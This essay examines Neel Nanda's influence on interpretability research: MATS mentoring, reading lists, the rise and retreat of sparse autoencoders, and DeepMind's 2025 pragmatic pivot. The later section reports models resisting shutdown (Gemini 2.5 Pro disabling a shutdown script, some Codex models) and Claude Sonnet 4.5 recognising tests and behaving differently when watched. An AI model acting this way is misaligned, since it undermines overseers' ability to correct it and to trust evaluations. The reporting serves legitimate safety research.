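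Nanda's influence is most direct in mentoring. According to *Neel Nanda*, MATS's page for applicants, he has mentored about 60 scholars. MATS has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, with more than 100 mentors, so roughly one in eight has worked with him. In August 2025, when he had mentored about 50 scholars, he counted more than 30 resulting papers, 15 of them at top conferences. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, an index of his publications at machine-learning venues, has 46 entries, not all of them from mentoring.

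Some former scholars now have influence of their own. Seven of the first 50 work at leading AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours, and one of them, Arthur Conmy, runs a group at Google DeepMind that tries to put interpretability methods into products.

The application process probably affects more people than the mentoring. For the cohort that began in autumn 2025, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. He planned to admit about 32 people to a five-week online phase and then about eight to a 12-week programme, where he would meet each pair of scholars for an hour and a half a week. He accepted any topic, but said he would be more excited about applications that matched his interests, and he supplied a long list of suitable problems. Even the people he turned down therefore had a reason to work on a topic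 he liked. He tried to make the exercise worthwhile for them too, and reported that some enjoyed it so much that they decided to pursue a research career.

Nanda's interests have changed, and MATS now tells applicants to expect a pragmatic approach, in line with the new direction his DeepMind team announced in December 2025.

### How the parts reinforce one another

A newcomer to interpretability can go from a first reading list to writing a paper without leaving Nanda's network. They might start with his reading list, which points them to a course by one of his former scholars, and run their first experiments with his library. For a first project, the 2025 guide suggests extending a paper, and its first example is a study by his MATS scholars of how chat models refuse harmful requests. If the project goes well, they can use it to apply to MATS. If he accepts them and they write a good paper,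 it may appear on the next reading list.

Nanda entered the field in a similar way. In the acknowledgements of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the full paper on modular addition, he thanked Olah for mentoring and said the project "would never have happened" without it. Jason Gross later wrote that this paper got him into mechanistic interpretability.

All of this could happen without favouritism. People recommend their own papers partly because they know them best, which is the reason Nanda gave when he apologised for linking to so much of his own work in the guide. Supervisors can also give better help on topics they understand. And more than half of the 2024 list came from other groups.

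A beginner may mistake one person's judgement for a consensus. Someone who finds the same technique on a reading list, in a course and in a mentor's project suggestions could reasonably conclude that it has three independent endorsements. If all three depend on what Nanda thought in 2024, they provide little more evidence of its value than one would. An information cascade can begin this way even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

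### Nanda's safeguards

Nanda has taken more care over this than curators usually do. He labelled both lists as personal opinion, declared a conflict of interest over his modular addition study in 2022, and withdrew the 200 problems when they went out of date. In the 2025 guide he warned that a famous co-author does not make a paper trustworthy, and said he was sure at least one of his own recent papers was "substantially false". He told 80,000 Hours that he refuses to give public estimates of when human-level AI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is, because people anchor too much on what prominent people say. He doesn't apply this rule to interpretability, where he knows more and people have more reason to defer to him.

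Nanda also corrects his claims in response to criticism. He had called the modular addition paper the "most (only?) truly rigorous" work of its kind. After Gross named three other papers that he thought were comparable, Nanda changed the phrase to "one of the most" and linked to the comment. He also added a caveat, with links to the criticism, after Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued that Elhage and colleagues had overstated how well they understood very small transformers. Neither correction added a paper to the list. Nanda had not read Gross's suggestions closely enough to recommend them, so readers had to follow the link to Gross's comment to find them.

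Nanda's 2025 guide has a section on avoiding fads, which he describes as lines of research that become very popular for about a year and then run into their limits. Newcomers who learn from older papers may not notice that the field has moved on. His examples are networks trained on toy problems such as modular addition, the search for circuits behind narrow tasks, and small improvements to sparse autoencoders. He had recommended work on all three in earlier lists and contributed to the first and last himself, so people who followed his earlier advice were among those most likely to need the warning. He told readers to treat the new advice as "nudges" because he might be wrong again.

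Elsewhere in the same guide, Nanda advises newcomers to "imitation learn a mentor's research taste", meaning the mentor's sense of which ideas are promising. He suggests that before each meeting, students write down what they expect the mentor to say, then compare it with what the mentor does say. Students can also rate their own project ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's ratings, then discuss the largest differences. He credits Olah with inspiring these exercises.

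A good argument for this method is that a mentor can rate 20 research ideas in a few minutes, while it can take months to learn whether one was any good. Discussing where their ratings differ should also teach students the mentor's reasons. Nanda also warns that many mentors have poor taste. But if dozens of students learn to predict the same person's ratings, they will tend to share that person's mistakes. Advice to avoid fads doesn't help much, because people usually need independent judgement to recognise a fad while it is still popular. Learning from many mentors with different views would reduce the risk, and MATS has more than 100 mentors, though not all of them work on interpretability.

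### How to test a reading list

No study seems to have measured how Nanda's lists affect what people read, cite or work on. His own evidence is informal. In a later review of the 2024 list, he estimated that the list took him five to ten hours and said he thought it had been useful to a lot of people. That is quite plausible, but it does not show what they would have read without it.

A researcher could start with a matched comparison. For each paper that joined a list, they would find an unlisted paper on a similar topic, of about the same age and with a similar citation record. They would then count citations in the year before and the year after Nanda published the list. If L₀ and L₁ are the average counts for listed papers before and after, and U₀ and U₁ are those for unlisted papers, the estimated effect is

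R = (L₁ / L₀) / (U₁ / U₀)

An R of 1 means that both groups grew at the same rate. Dividing by the growth of the unlisted papers corrects for the growth of the field. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Average citations per paper (invented) | Two years before | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed papers | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Similar unlisted papers | 20 | 28 | 42 |

Citations to listed papers doubled after the list was published, while those to unlisted papers rose by half, so R = 2.0 / 1.5 ≈ 1.33. This would mean the list raised citations by a third if both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. But citations to listed papers were already growing faster in the two years before the list, when the ratio was (30/20) / (28/20) ≈ 1.07. If that lead had continued, the list would account for a factor of only 1.33 / 1.07 ≈ 1.24, or about 12 of the 60 citations.

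Real papers would be harder to study. All 31 entries that were new in 2024 were less than two years old, so a researcher would have to count their citations by quarter rather than by year, and the newest have almost no earlier citations. One very popular paper can account for most of the citations in a group of 20, so medians would be more stable than averages. Repeating the analysis without citations from Nanda and his scholars would also be worthwhile, because they know these papers whether or not the papers are on a list.

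Even a careful comparison could not separate the list's effect from Nanda's ability to spot papers that are about to become popular. In 2024 he chose eight papers on sparse autoencoders when interest in the method was already rising fast. He also promotes many papers through channels such as Twitter posts and video walkthroughs, so R would combine all of these effects. R could also understate the list's effect, because people the list brings into the field may go on to cite unlisted papers, which would raise the comparison group's citations too.

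The test would also provide little evidence about how researchers choose topics. To study that, a researcher could ask people who recently published papers how they found their research questions, or compare how many projects started from the 200 problems with how many started from similar problems that Nanda left out.

Nanda could run a better test. He has written that the 2024 list "direly needs an update". Before publishing an update, he could collect 40 papers he considers borderline, include 20 at random, and keep the other 20 private for a year. Researchers have already run similar experiments on the order of items in a list. With only 40 papers, the estimate would be rough and could easily miss a small effect. But his skill at choosing good papers could not explain a large difference between the two groups, because he would have chosen all 40.

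## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

In July 2024, Nanda withdrew his list of 200 open problems because it left out sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, his team at Google DeepMind cut back its research on them. Researchers documented this episode unusually well, publishing the first results, the improvements, the failed tests and their reassessments within three years.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

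Single neurons are usually poor units of explanation, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Olah's group found with cars and dogs. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network with more concepts than neurons gives each concept a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many neurons, and lets the directions overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this hypothesis as

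x = Σⱼ aⱼ fⱼ

where x is the list of activations, fⱼ is the direction of concept j and aⱼ is how strongly that concept is present. For any one input, nearly all the aⱼ are zero, because a sentence about cars rarely also concerns DNA and contract law.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover these directions from a large sample of activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns x into a longer list of numbers, z, whose entries researchers call latents:

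z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The decoder then gives each latent a direction of its own and adds the results to form a reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on active latents, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate any number of latents, and they would probably be no more meaningful than the neurons. The latents can far outnumber the activations they describe. Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents to describe the 2,304 activations in one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

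As a small example, take a model with two neurons and three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: cars at (0, 1), dogs at (0.87, −0.5) and boats at (−0.87, −0.5). The second neuron responds to all three, going up for cars and down for the others. Suppose the autoencoder has learned these directions. Its encoder measures how far an activation points along each one and sets negative results to zero. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

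| Text about | Neurons | Latents (cars, dogs, boats) | Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | (0, 2) | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Dogs | (1.73, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (1.73, −1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cars and dogs | (1.73, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.87, 0.5) | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Each latent responds to only one concept, although both neurons respond to more than one. When cars and dogs appear together, their directions partly cancel and the encoder finds only half of each, so the method works best when few concepts are active at once. The penalty also distorts the numbers slightly. In the first row, a value of 1.95 instead of 2 would increase the error by 0.0025 but reduce the penalty by 0.005, so training would arrive at 1.95.

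The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the passages that activate it most, or by having a language model read them. In the automated version, one model writes a description, such as "legal terms", and another uses it to predict which unseen passages activate the latent. The share of correct predictions is the latent's interpretability score.

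### Two papers and a wave of variants

Two teams published the founding results in the autumn of 2023, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic. Both showed that people could interpret many latents in small language models, and between them they found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, trace sparse autoencoders to 2011, and a paper at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 had already made sentence representations sparse and interpretable. In 2023, the two teams showed that the approach worked inside transformers. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, is therefore too generous in crediting them with inventing the method.

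In 2024, Anthropic scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. It also briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a version with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge amplified, which made the model talk about the bridge constantly. People could understand the demonstration without knowing what an autoencoder was. OpenAI applied the method to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, so outsiders didn't have to train their own.

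Meanwhile, researchers redesigned the autoencoder repeatedly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, list eight versions with their dates:

| Date | Version | Main change | Nanda a co-author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | ReLU | The original design | No |
| April 2024 | Updated ReLU | Revised training | No |
| May 2024 | Gated | Decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly | Yes |
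| June 2024 | TopK | Keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each input | No |
| July 2024 | JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each latent | Yes |
| July 2024 | BatchTopK | Shares a fixed number of latents across a batch of inputs | Yes |
| July 2024 | p-annealing | Changes the penalty gradually during training | No |
| December 2024 | Matryoshka | Learns nested sets of latents of different sizes | Yes |

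Seven of the eight appeared in less than eight months. Some solved real problems, such as the shrinkage in the example above. They also attracted researchers because anyone working on one could train a new version, plot its reconstruction error against the number of active latents, and quickly see whether it beat the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that such measures are easy to optimise but may not reflect how well anyone understands the model.

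### How large the surge was, and who caused it

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available count. It reviews 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language research: one from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading these figures as a growth curve, because they selected the studies for a review and dated each by its latest version, so a 2024 preprint published in 2025 counts for 2025. Still, the figures show no sign that publication collapsed after DeepMind's cutback. The 2026 group includes preprints from August and September, well over a year later.

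The kind of work seems to have changed. Studies mainly about autoencoder design made up 5 of 18 studies in 2024 (28 per cent), 12 of 53 in 2025 (23 per cent) and 10 of 66 in 2026 (15 per cent), while the number of studies of speech and images rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. The counts are small, and the reviewers' interests may have affected them.

Part of the increase reflects the growth of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 3 publications from 2022 that named mechanistic interpretability, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. Research on autoencoders probably grew faster, but the two counts use different sources, so they can't be compared precisely.

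Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the surge to Anthropic's promising results in 2023. Garriga-Alonso blames much of it on Nanda's charisma and the "sheer amount of excitable young people he was mentoring". He gives no figures, but Nanda's name is on four of the eight designs, which fits his explanation. Both explanations could be right, since the people Nanda mentored could have followed up Anthropic's results. Free tools must have helped too, and some of them would have appeared without Anthropic or Nanda, since OpenAI was working on the method independently.

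### Tests against simple methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an autoencoder's latents directly. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that good latents should help with some practical task. Their study was a MATS project with Nanda as senior author, so one of the method's best-known promoters helped run a demanding test of it.

The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline came from a front page, and trained probes to answer them from a model's activations. Some probes applied one of five standard methods to the raw activations. Others used the 16 or 128 autoencoder latents that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples. The researchers then imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data before looking at the test data. If autoencoders are useful,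 adding them to the practitioner's options should raise the test score. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

Autoencoders did not help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, although they should have been more likely to help in these conditions because meaningful latents should keep a probe from relying on accidental patterns. They also performed worse than ordinary probes when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

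Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues produced a similar effect by letting the autoencoder probe read every token of a passage and the ordinary probe only the last. The autoencoder probe then won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, but this fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probe also had a good way to use all the tokens. They also compared the eight designs and found that probe performance had improved only slightly over a year of better reconstructions, and that the improvement was not statistically significant.

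In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders could steer a model by changing its activations so that its answers included a chosen concept. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scored 0 overall. They also measured how well each method detected concepts in text.

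| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, latent chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, beat the autoencoder on both tasks. A researcher averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction.

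The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused most of the autoencoder's trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the latent, its score rose nearly to that of the best method, though counting words did about as well. The same change did not help with steering. Jørgensen and Hansen later labelled latents using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, screened them for their effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Their autoencoders came close to LoRA but still trailed prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between latents and tags, whereas Wu and colleagues had to steer towards whatever concepts they had sampled. This shows that some latents steer well, but steering towards a concept that somebody else has chosen is harder.

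### DeepMind's test and its retreat

A DeepMind team that included Nanda (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) chose a task that matters for safety, detecting harmful requests even when users disguise them with a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals). The team trained probes on 4,046 examples with four kinds of jailbreak, then tested them on 3,850 examples from other datasets with two new kinds. Both sets also included requests that looked harmful but were not, such as requests only to capitalize a harmful-sounding text.

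The team expected ordinary linear probes to do better on familiar data, and autoencoder probes to do better on the new jailbreaks because they relied on only a few meaningful latents. Instead, the linear probes were almost perfect on both. Autoencoder probes using five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but got worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too few real conversations, and retrained them on some. The autoencoder probes improved but still did worse than the linear probes.

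The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, such as brackets at the end. The team removed these differences before the final comparison and acknowledged that this slightly favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets instead of harm. The team also thought it could probably have found the problem without autoencoders, given more time.

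The team also cited the failures on probing and steering above, and another on making models forget dangerous knowledge. Autoencoders also missed some concepts, and a specialised latent could replace a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with A might not activate on "ant" because the latent for ants already covered it. The few clear successes were mostly in narrow or contrived settings. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. It concluded that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them, though it said it was not giving up on them and did not think everyone else should.

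The team had become more critical of its own record by December 2025, when it announced a wider change of strategy. It thought it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by measuring progress with reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks, and that it had learned little in the first six months about whether the method could deliver what it hoped for. It still considered autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but had cut back because it did not think they were useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

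Sam Marks, who had used autoencoders to trace circuits, objected to the March argument in the comments. He thought that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, because a probe learns the property of interest directly from labelled examples. He therefore saw the result as evidence about the value of interpretability in general, not autoencoders in particular. Another commenter added that latents contain strictly less information than the activations they summarise. A DeepMind researcher replied that harmful intent was an important target, and that if linear probes could find it and autoencoders could not, this still counted against autoencoders.

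Both points seem partly right. The test cannot show that the latents are wrong, but a safety team choosing a monitor only needs to know which method works better. Marks also accepted that good baselines had made some of the method's successes less impressive. In the contest to find a model's hidden goal, for example, the quickest team had used an autoencoder, but searching the training data by meaning had also worked well.

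### The case for keeping them

Anthropic continued to build on the method. Garriga-Alonso describes a technique, which he credits to Marks, for working with an imperfect autoencoder. Researchers split the activations into the reconstruction and whatever it misses:

x = x̂ + e

They keep the error e as a separate part of the circuit, so the model behaves exactly as before. If e matters little for a particular answer, the latents explain that answer fairly well. If it matters a lot, the researchers know that their explanation is incomplete. According to Garriga-Alonso, Anthropic used this approach for the many circuits it traced in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model". Those circuits relied on transcoders, which are similar to autoencoders but imitate what a part of the model does instead of reconstructing its activations. DeepMind had also expressed doubts about transcoders, but a participant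 in the discussion of its post praised Anthropic's new papers as a source of hypotheses, partly because Anthropic no longer assumed that the method revealed the model's true concepts.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) offer the clearest defence of sparse autoencoders in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative results concern known concepts, for which a researcher can collect examples and train a probe. In their view, autoencoders are much more promising for discovering unknown concepts, for instance when a social scientist wants to learn what distinguishes two large sets of texts. They acknowledge that someone could accept this argument and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

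This distinction fits the evidence well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after most of the results were in, and claims of discovery also need to be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to find that many sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset were ungrammatical, then found that an ordinary probe pointed to the same problem. A single latent did classify the mislabelled sentences better than both an ordinary probe and a larger autoencoder probe. Autoencoders also have a practical advantage, since researchers can already look up descriptions of many latents on a public website.

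Garriga-Alonso thinks the field has overcorrected. People now tell him that autoencoders don't work and imply that he should study something else. He replies that they find a good number of interpretable concepts, and that decomposing a model into concepts is the only way to understand it fully. He acknowledges that they did not help in his own research and still explain only about 80 per cent of the variation in activations. His hope for them rests mostly on better engineering. Lee Sharkey, who had co-written Cunningham's 2023 paper, was less optimistic. He and his group had moved to decomposing a model's weights because he doubted the theory behind autoencoders.

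### Random baselines and unreliable benchmarks

Other studies tested whether the usual scores distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these autoencoders got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those for trained models. The paper was originally called "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers". The new title presents the result as a flaw in the scores, which is also how Garriga-Alonso interprets it.

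Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the autoencoder. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with a realistic mixture of common and rare ones. Three of four leading designs explained 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right concepts.

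The researchers then trained autoencoders on real activations while keeping the latents' directions close to their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test that edits facts inside the model. This is only limited evidence that training the directions doesn't matter, because each could still turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real concept, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the factual editing score fell to about 0.6 and the autoencoder explained 58 per cent of the variation instead of 85. Training the directions therefore makes a measurable difference, but on some scores the difference is worryingly small.

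Chanin helped create SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for comparing autoencoders, and later audited it in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. If two autoencoders are tested once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation of those repeated runs for the difference to be reliable. On one version of a test called targeted probe perturbation, the average score was 0.094 and the required difference was 0.083, so almost any comparison would be meaningless.

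Chanin also tracked the scores during training. On some settings of this test and of another, spurious correlation removal, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained, and he advised researchers to stop using both. He then trained four variants of one design, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, the best variant differed with each seed, so a researcher who tested four similar designs once and published the best could easily have been reporting luck. The most reliable practical test was based on the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled to challenge the method.

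### Herding or trial and error

Researchers took more than a year to compare sparse autoencoders with strong baselines, even though most of the early tests needed no new ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier negative results on practical tasks, both from the autumn of 2024.

| Test | Date | Months after October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Separating facts about places; removing dangerous knowledge | September and October 2024 | 11 to 12 |
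| Steering; models with random parameters | January 2025 | 15 |
| 113 probing tasks | February 2025 | 16 |
| Harmful intent under new jailbreaks | March 2025 | 17 |
| Autoencoders with random parts | February 2026 | 28 |
| Audit of SAEBench | May 2026 | 31 |

Some of this delay was reasonable. Testing a weak autoencoder on a tiny model would have shown little about what the method could do, and the steering, probing and jailbreak studies all used Gemma Scope, which outsiders could not download until August 2024. Three serious tests within about seven months is quite fast. DeepMind's original bet was also defensible, because a method that made models easy to read would have helped with almost everything else in interpretability. Trial and error then worked as it should, since several people who had promoted the method tested it and published unfavorable results.

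But the baselines were old. Computational linguists had learned around 2018 to compare their probes with random representations. A commenter on DeepMind's post recalled finding at MATS in 2023 that difference in means worked very well for detection and steering. The commenter's group published the result only as a figure in another paper and never compared the method with autoencoders, which Cunningham was then developing in the same programme. A comparison on a small model would have taken few resources, and it might have persuaded some people to find a practical use for autoencoders before designing a sixth or seventh version. Here the field does look like a herd, because each team could reasonably assume that the method was worth improving when so many others were improving it.

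The retreat may have involved herding too. Garriga-Alonso identifies DeepMind's announcement as the turning point, although two of the main negative studies had appeared one and two months earlier. People who now dismiss autoencoders entirely also go further than DeepMind did. The number of new projects should have started falling after the steering results came out in January 2025 if researchers were responding to evidence, or after DeepMind's announcement in March if they were following a prominent team. These dates are too close together for publication counts to show which explanation is right, but researchers could still say when they dropped a project and what they had read by then.

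## Google DeepMind's December 2025 call for pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, about nine months after cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the larger goal of near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks. The main announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), explains how the team now chooses and judges projects. The team suggested research areas in a companion post, because readers might accept its way of working but want to apply it to other problems. Curators rarely argue so openly for a change of direction, and several people with large audiences of their own replied.

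### The argument for pragmatism

The team's priority is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, turns out well. It wants research to be useful within about ten years, and especially values work that would help within two to five. The team accepts that parts of its framework matter less to someone who rejects these premises, such as a researcher who studies neural networks out of scientific interest, but still thinks that person should test their insights on objective tasks.

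The DeepMind team gave two main reasons for changing course. AI models had become more interesting to study because they now showed behaviour that had barely appeared before 2025, such as recognising when they were being tested. The team was also disappointed with progress on reverse engineering models. One obstacle is self-repair, in which other parts of a network may compensate when researchers switch one part off, so the experiment doesn't reveal what that part did.

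Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star", a useful goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Researchers can't experiment on future models, so they choose a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. They judge a proxy by whether success on it would make them believe they had got closer to the goal. Researchers can also start by exploring whatever interests them, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that confirms what they have found.

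The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve a series of maths problems and could disable a script that would shut it down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the script even when told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied, and they never had to examine its activations. This explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

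Research like this does not fit the usual definition of mechanistic interpretability, as the team acknowledged. It divided the possibilities by method and aim:

| | To understand the model | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model's internals | Tracing a circuit | Steering; probes that detect misuse |
| Without using them | Reading the model's written reasoning | Most ordinary machine learning |

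The team had previously limited its work to the top left box. It now included everything except the bottom right in its scope, and cared little about what people called the work.

### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example was Anthropic's pre-release alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

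Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this awareness. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda described how. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test" and on another such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference between them is a steering vector:

v = a(test) − a(real user)

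They then subtracted this vector from the activations x while the model took the alignment tests:

x′ = x − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, the model behaved badly in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

Nanda concluded that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been basically useless for this problem, while one pair of prompts had solved much of it. Google DeepMind added that sparse autoencoders had not beaten the steering vector, although researchers had developed them partly to find cleaner directions for concepts.

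This is a strong example, because a company needed to know how a model would behave before releasing it. But the model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8 per cent, because the steering only partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. The true rate could also be lower if the vector contained concepts related to misconduct as well as tests, because subtracting it might then cause bad behaviour that the model would never otherwise show. DeepMind's team raised this possibility and thought it unlikely. Researchers could check by subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

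The example supports using simple methods more than it supports organising research around proxy tasks. Lindsey told DeepMind's team that he found objective tasks useful for validating a final result, but not particularly helpful while looking for one. His group tended to explore an odd behaviour with every available tool until they understood its cause. The DeepMind team considered his group unusually good at this and expected most readers to need firmer limits.

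### Advice for the next researcher

DeepMind's team invited researchers in industry and academia to join it, but claimed only that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on, would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. The team did not want reverse engineering to stop. Its members agreed that curiosity should still drive some of the field, but disagreed about how much.

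The team also named people who had made similar arguments earlier, including Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt. It thanked Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety research, for having been right about many of these points well before the rest of the team. These credits help readers weigh the advice, because they show that the team changed its mind partly because of these critics, so its agreement with them is not fully independent evidence that they are right.

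Advice about what one more researcher should work on is hard to give in public, because its value depends on how many people take it. Suppose that 70 of a field's 100 researchers do open-ended work and 30 do pragmatic work, and that an even split would be best, so 20 people should switch. All 70 read the same post, and each correctly concludes that the next person should switch. If 50 of them do, the field ends up with 20 open-ended researchers and 80 pragmatic ones, which is further from the best split than before. Newcomers would probably respond most, since they have no unfinished projects to abandon.

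These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to know the real ones. The team said it could not easily tell whether too many people were attempting ambitious reverse engineering. It had the impression that most of the field preferred curiosity-driven research, a broader category.

Beyond marginal changes, the team recommended that everyone judge ambitious reverse engineering by its practical results on tasks, not by how closely it approximates a model. If reviewers and funders adopted this standard, a project that needed ten years to produce anything useful would look like a failure for most of that time, even if few people were working on it.

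### Curiosity and the pursuit of impact

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, was sceptical of the reasoning behind the pivot. He argued in a comment on the post that asking which research will have the most impact steers people away from important discoveries, because these often come from "open-ended curiosity" and a wish to understand things fully. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them. Ngo also worried that research on how models behave in tests might start as an attempt to fix the models and end up mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

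Shah replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from the more modest kind of work Ngo was criticising. Ngo said that engineering might well reduce the risk, but he did not want to rely on luck. He still considered pragmatic interpretability more principled than much other safety research.

The examples of Newton and Darwin show that planning for impact can miss a breakthrough, but not how often curiosity produces one, because history mostly forgets the people whose curiosity led nowhere. Chris Potts of Stanford, whom DeepMind's team credited as an influence, gives an example from interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*: the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. The circuits researchers had set out to understand transformers, so this supports Ngo's claim that such benefits are hard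 to foresee. However, this benefit made AI more capable without obviously making it safer. Another commenter similarly pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

DeepMind's team agreed that undirected research might produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, but argued that many researchers probably do too much of it because they find it appealing. This is plausible for people who choose their own projects and less plausible for students who need results in a few months.

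*What just happened?* (2026), an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, extends the objection to a decade of safety research. It argues that people can justify almost any project by its expected impact because they can choose which possible futures to think about. For example, some colleagues saw WebGPT, a language model that could browse the web, as safety research because looking things up might make models more honest. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. North Stars have the same weakness, since a team can usually find a story in which the work it already wanted to do helps the world. Proxy tasks can test whether a method works but not whether that story is true.

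### Hendrycks on genius worship

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for changing direction in public, saying that most people do so quietly. He also urged the community to reflect on its "genius worship culture", naming Olah. He said the approach had dominated for years although its failure was entirely foreseeable. So many readers disagreed with the comment that he added a note saying he was surprised.

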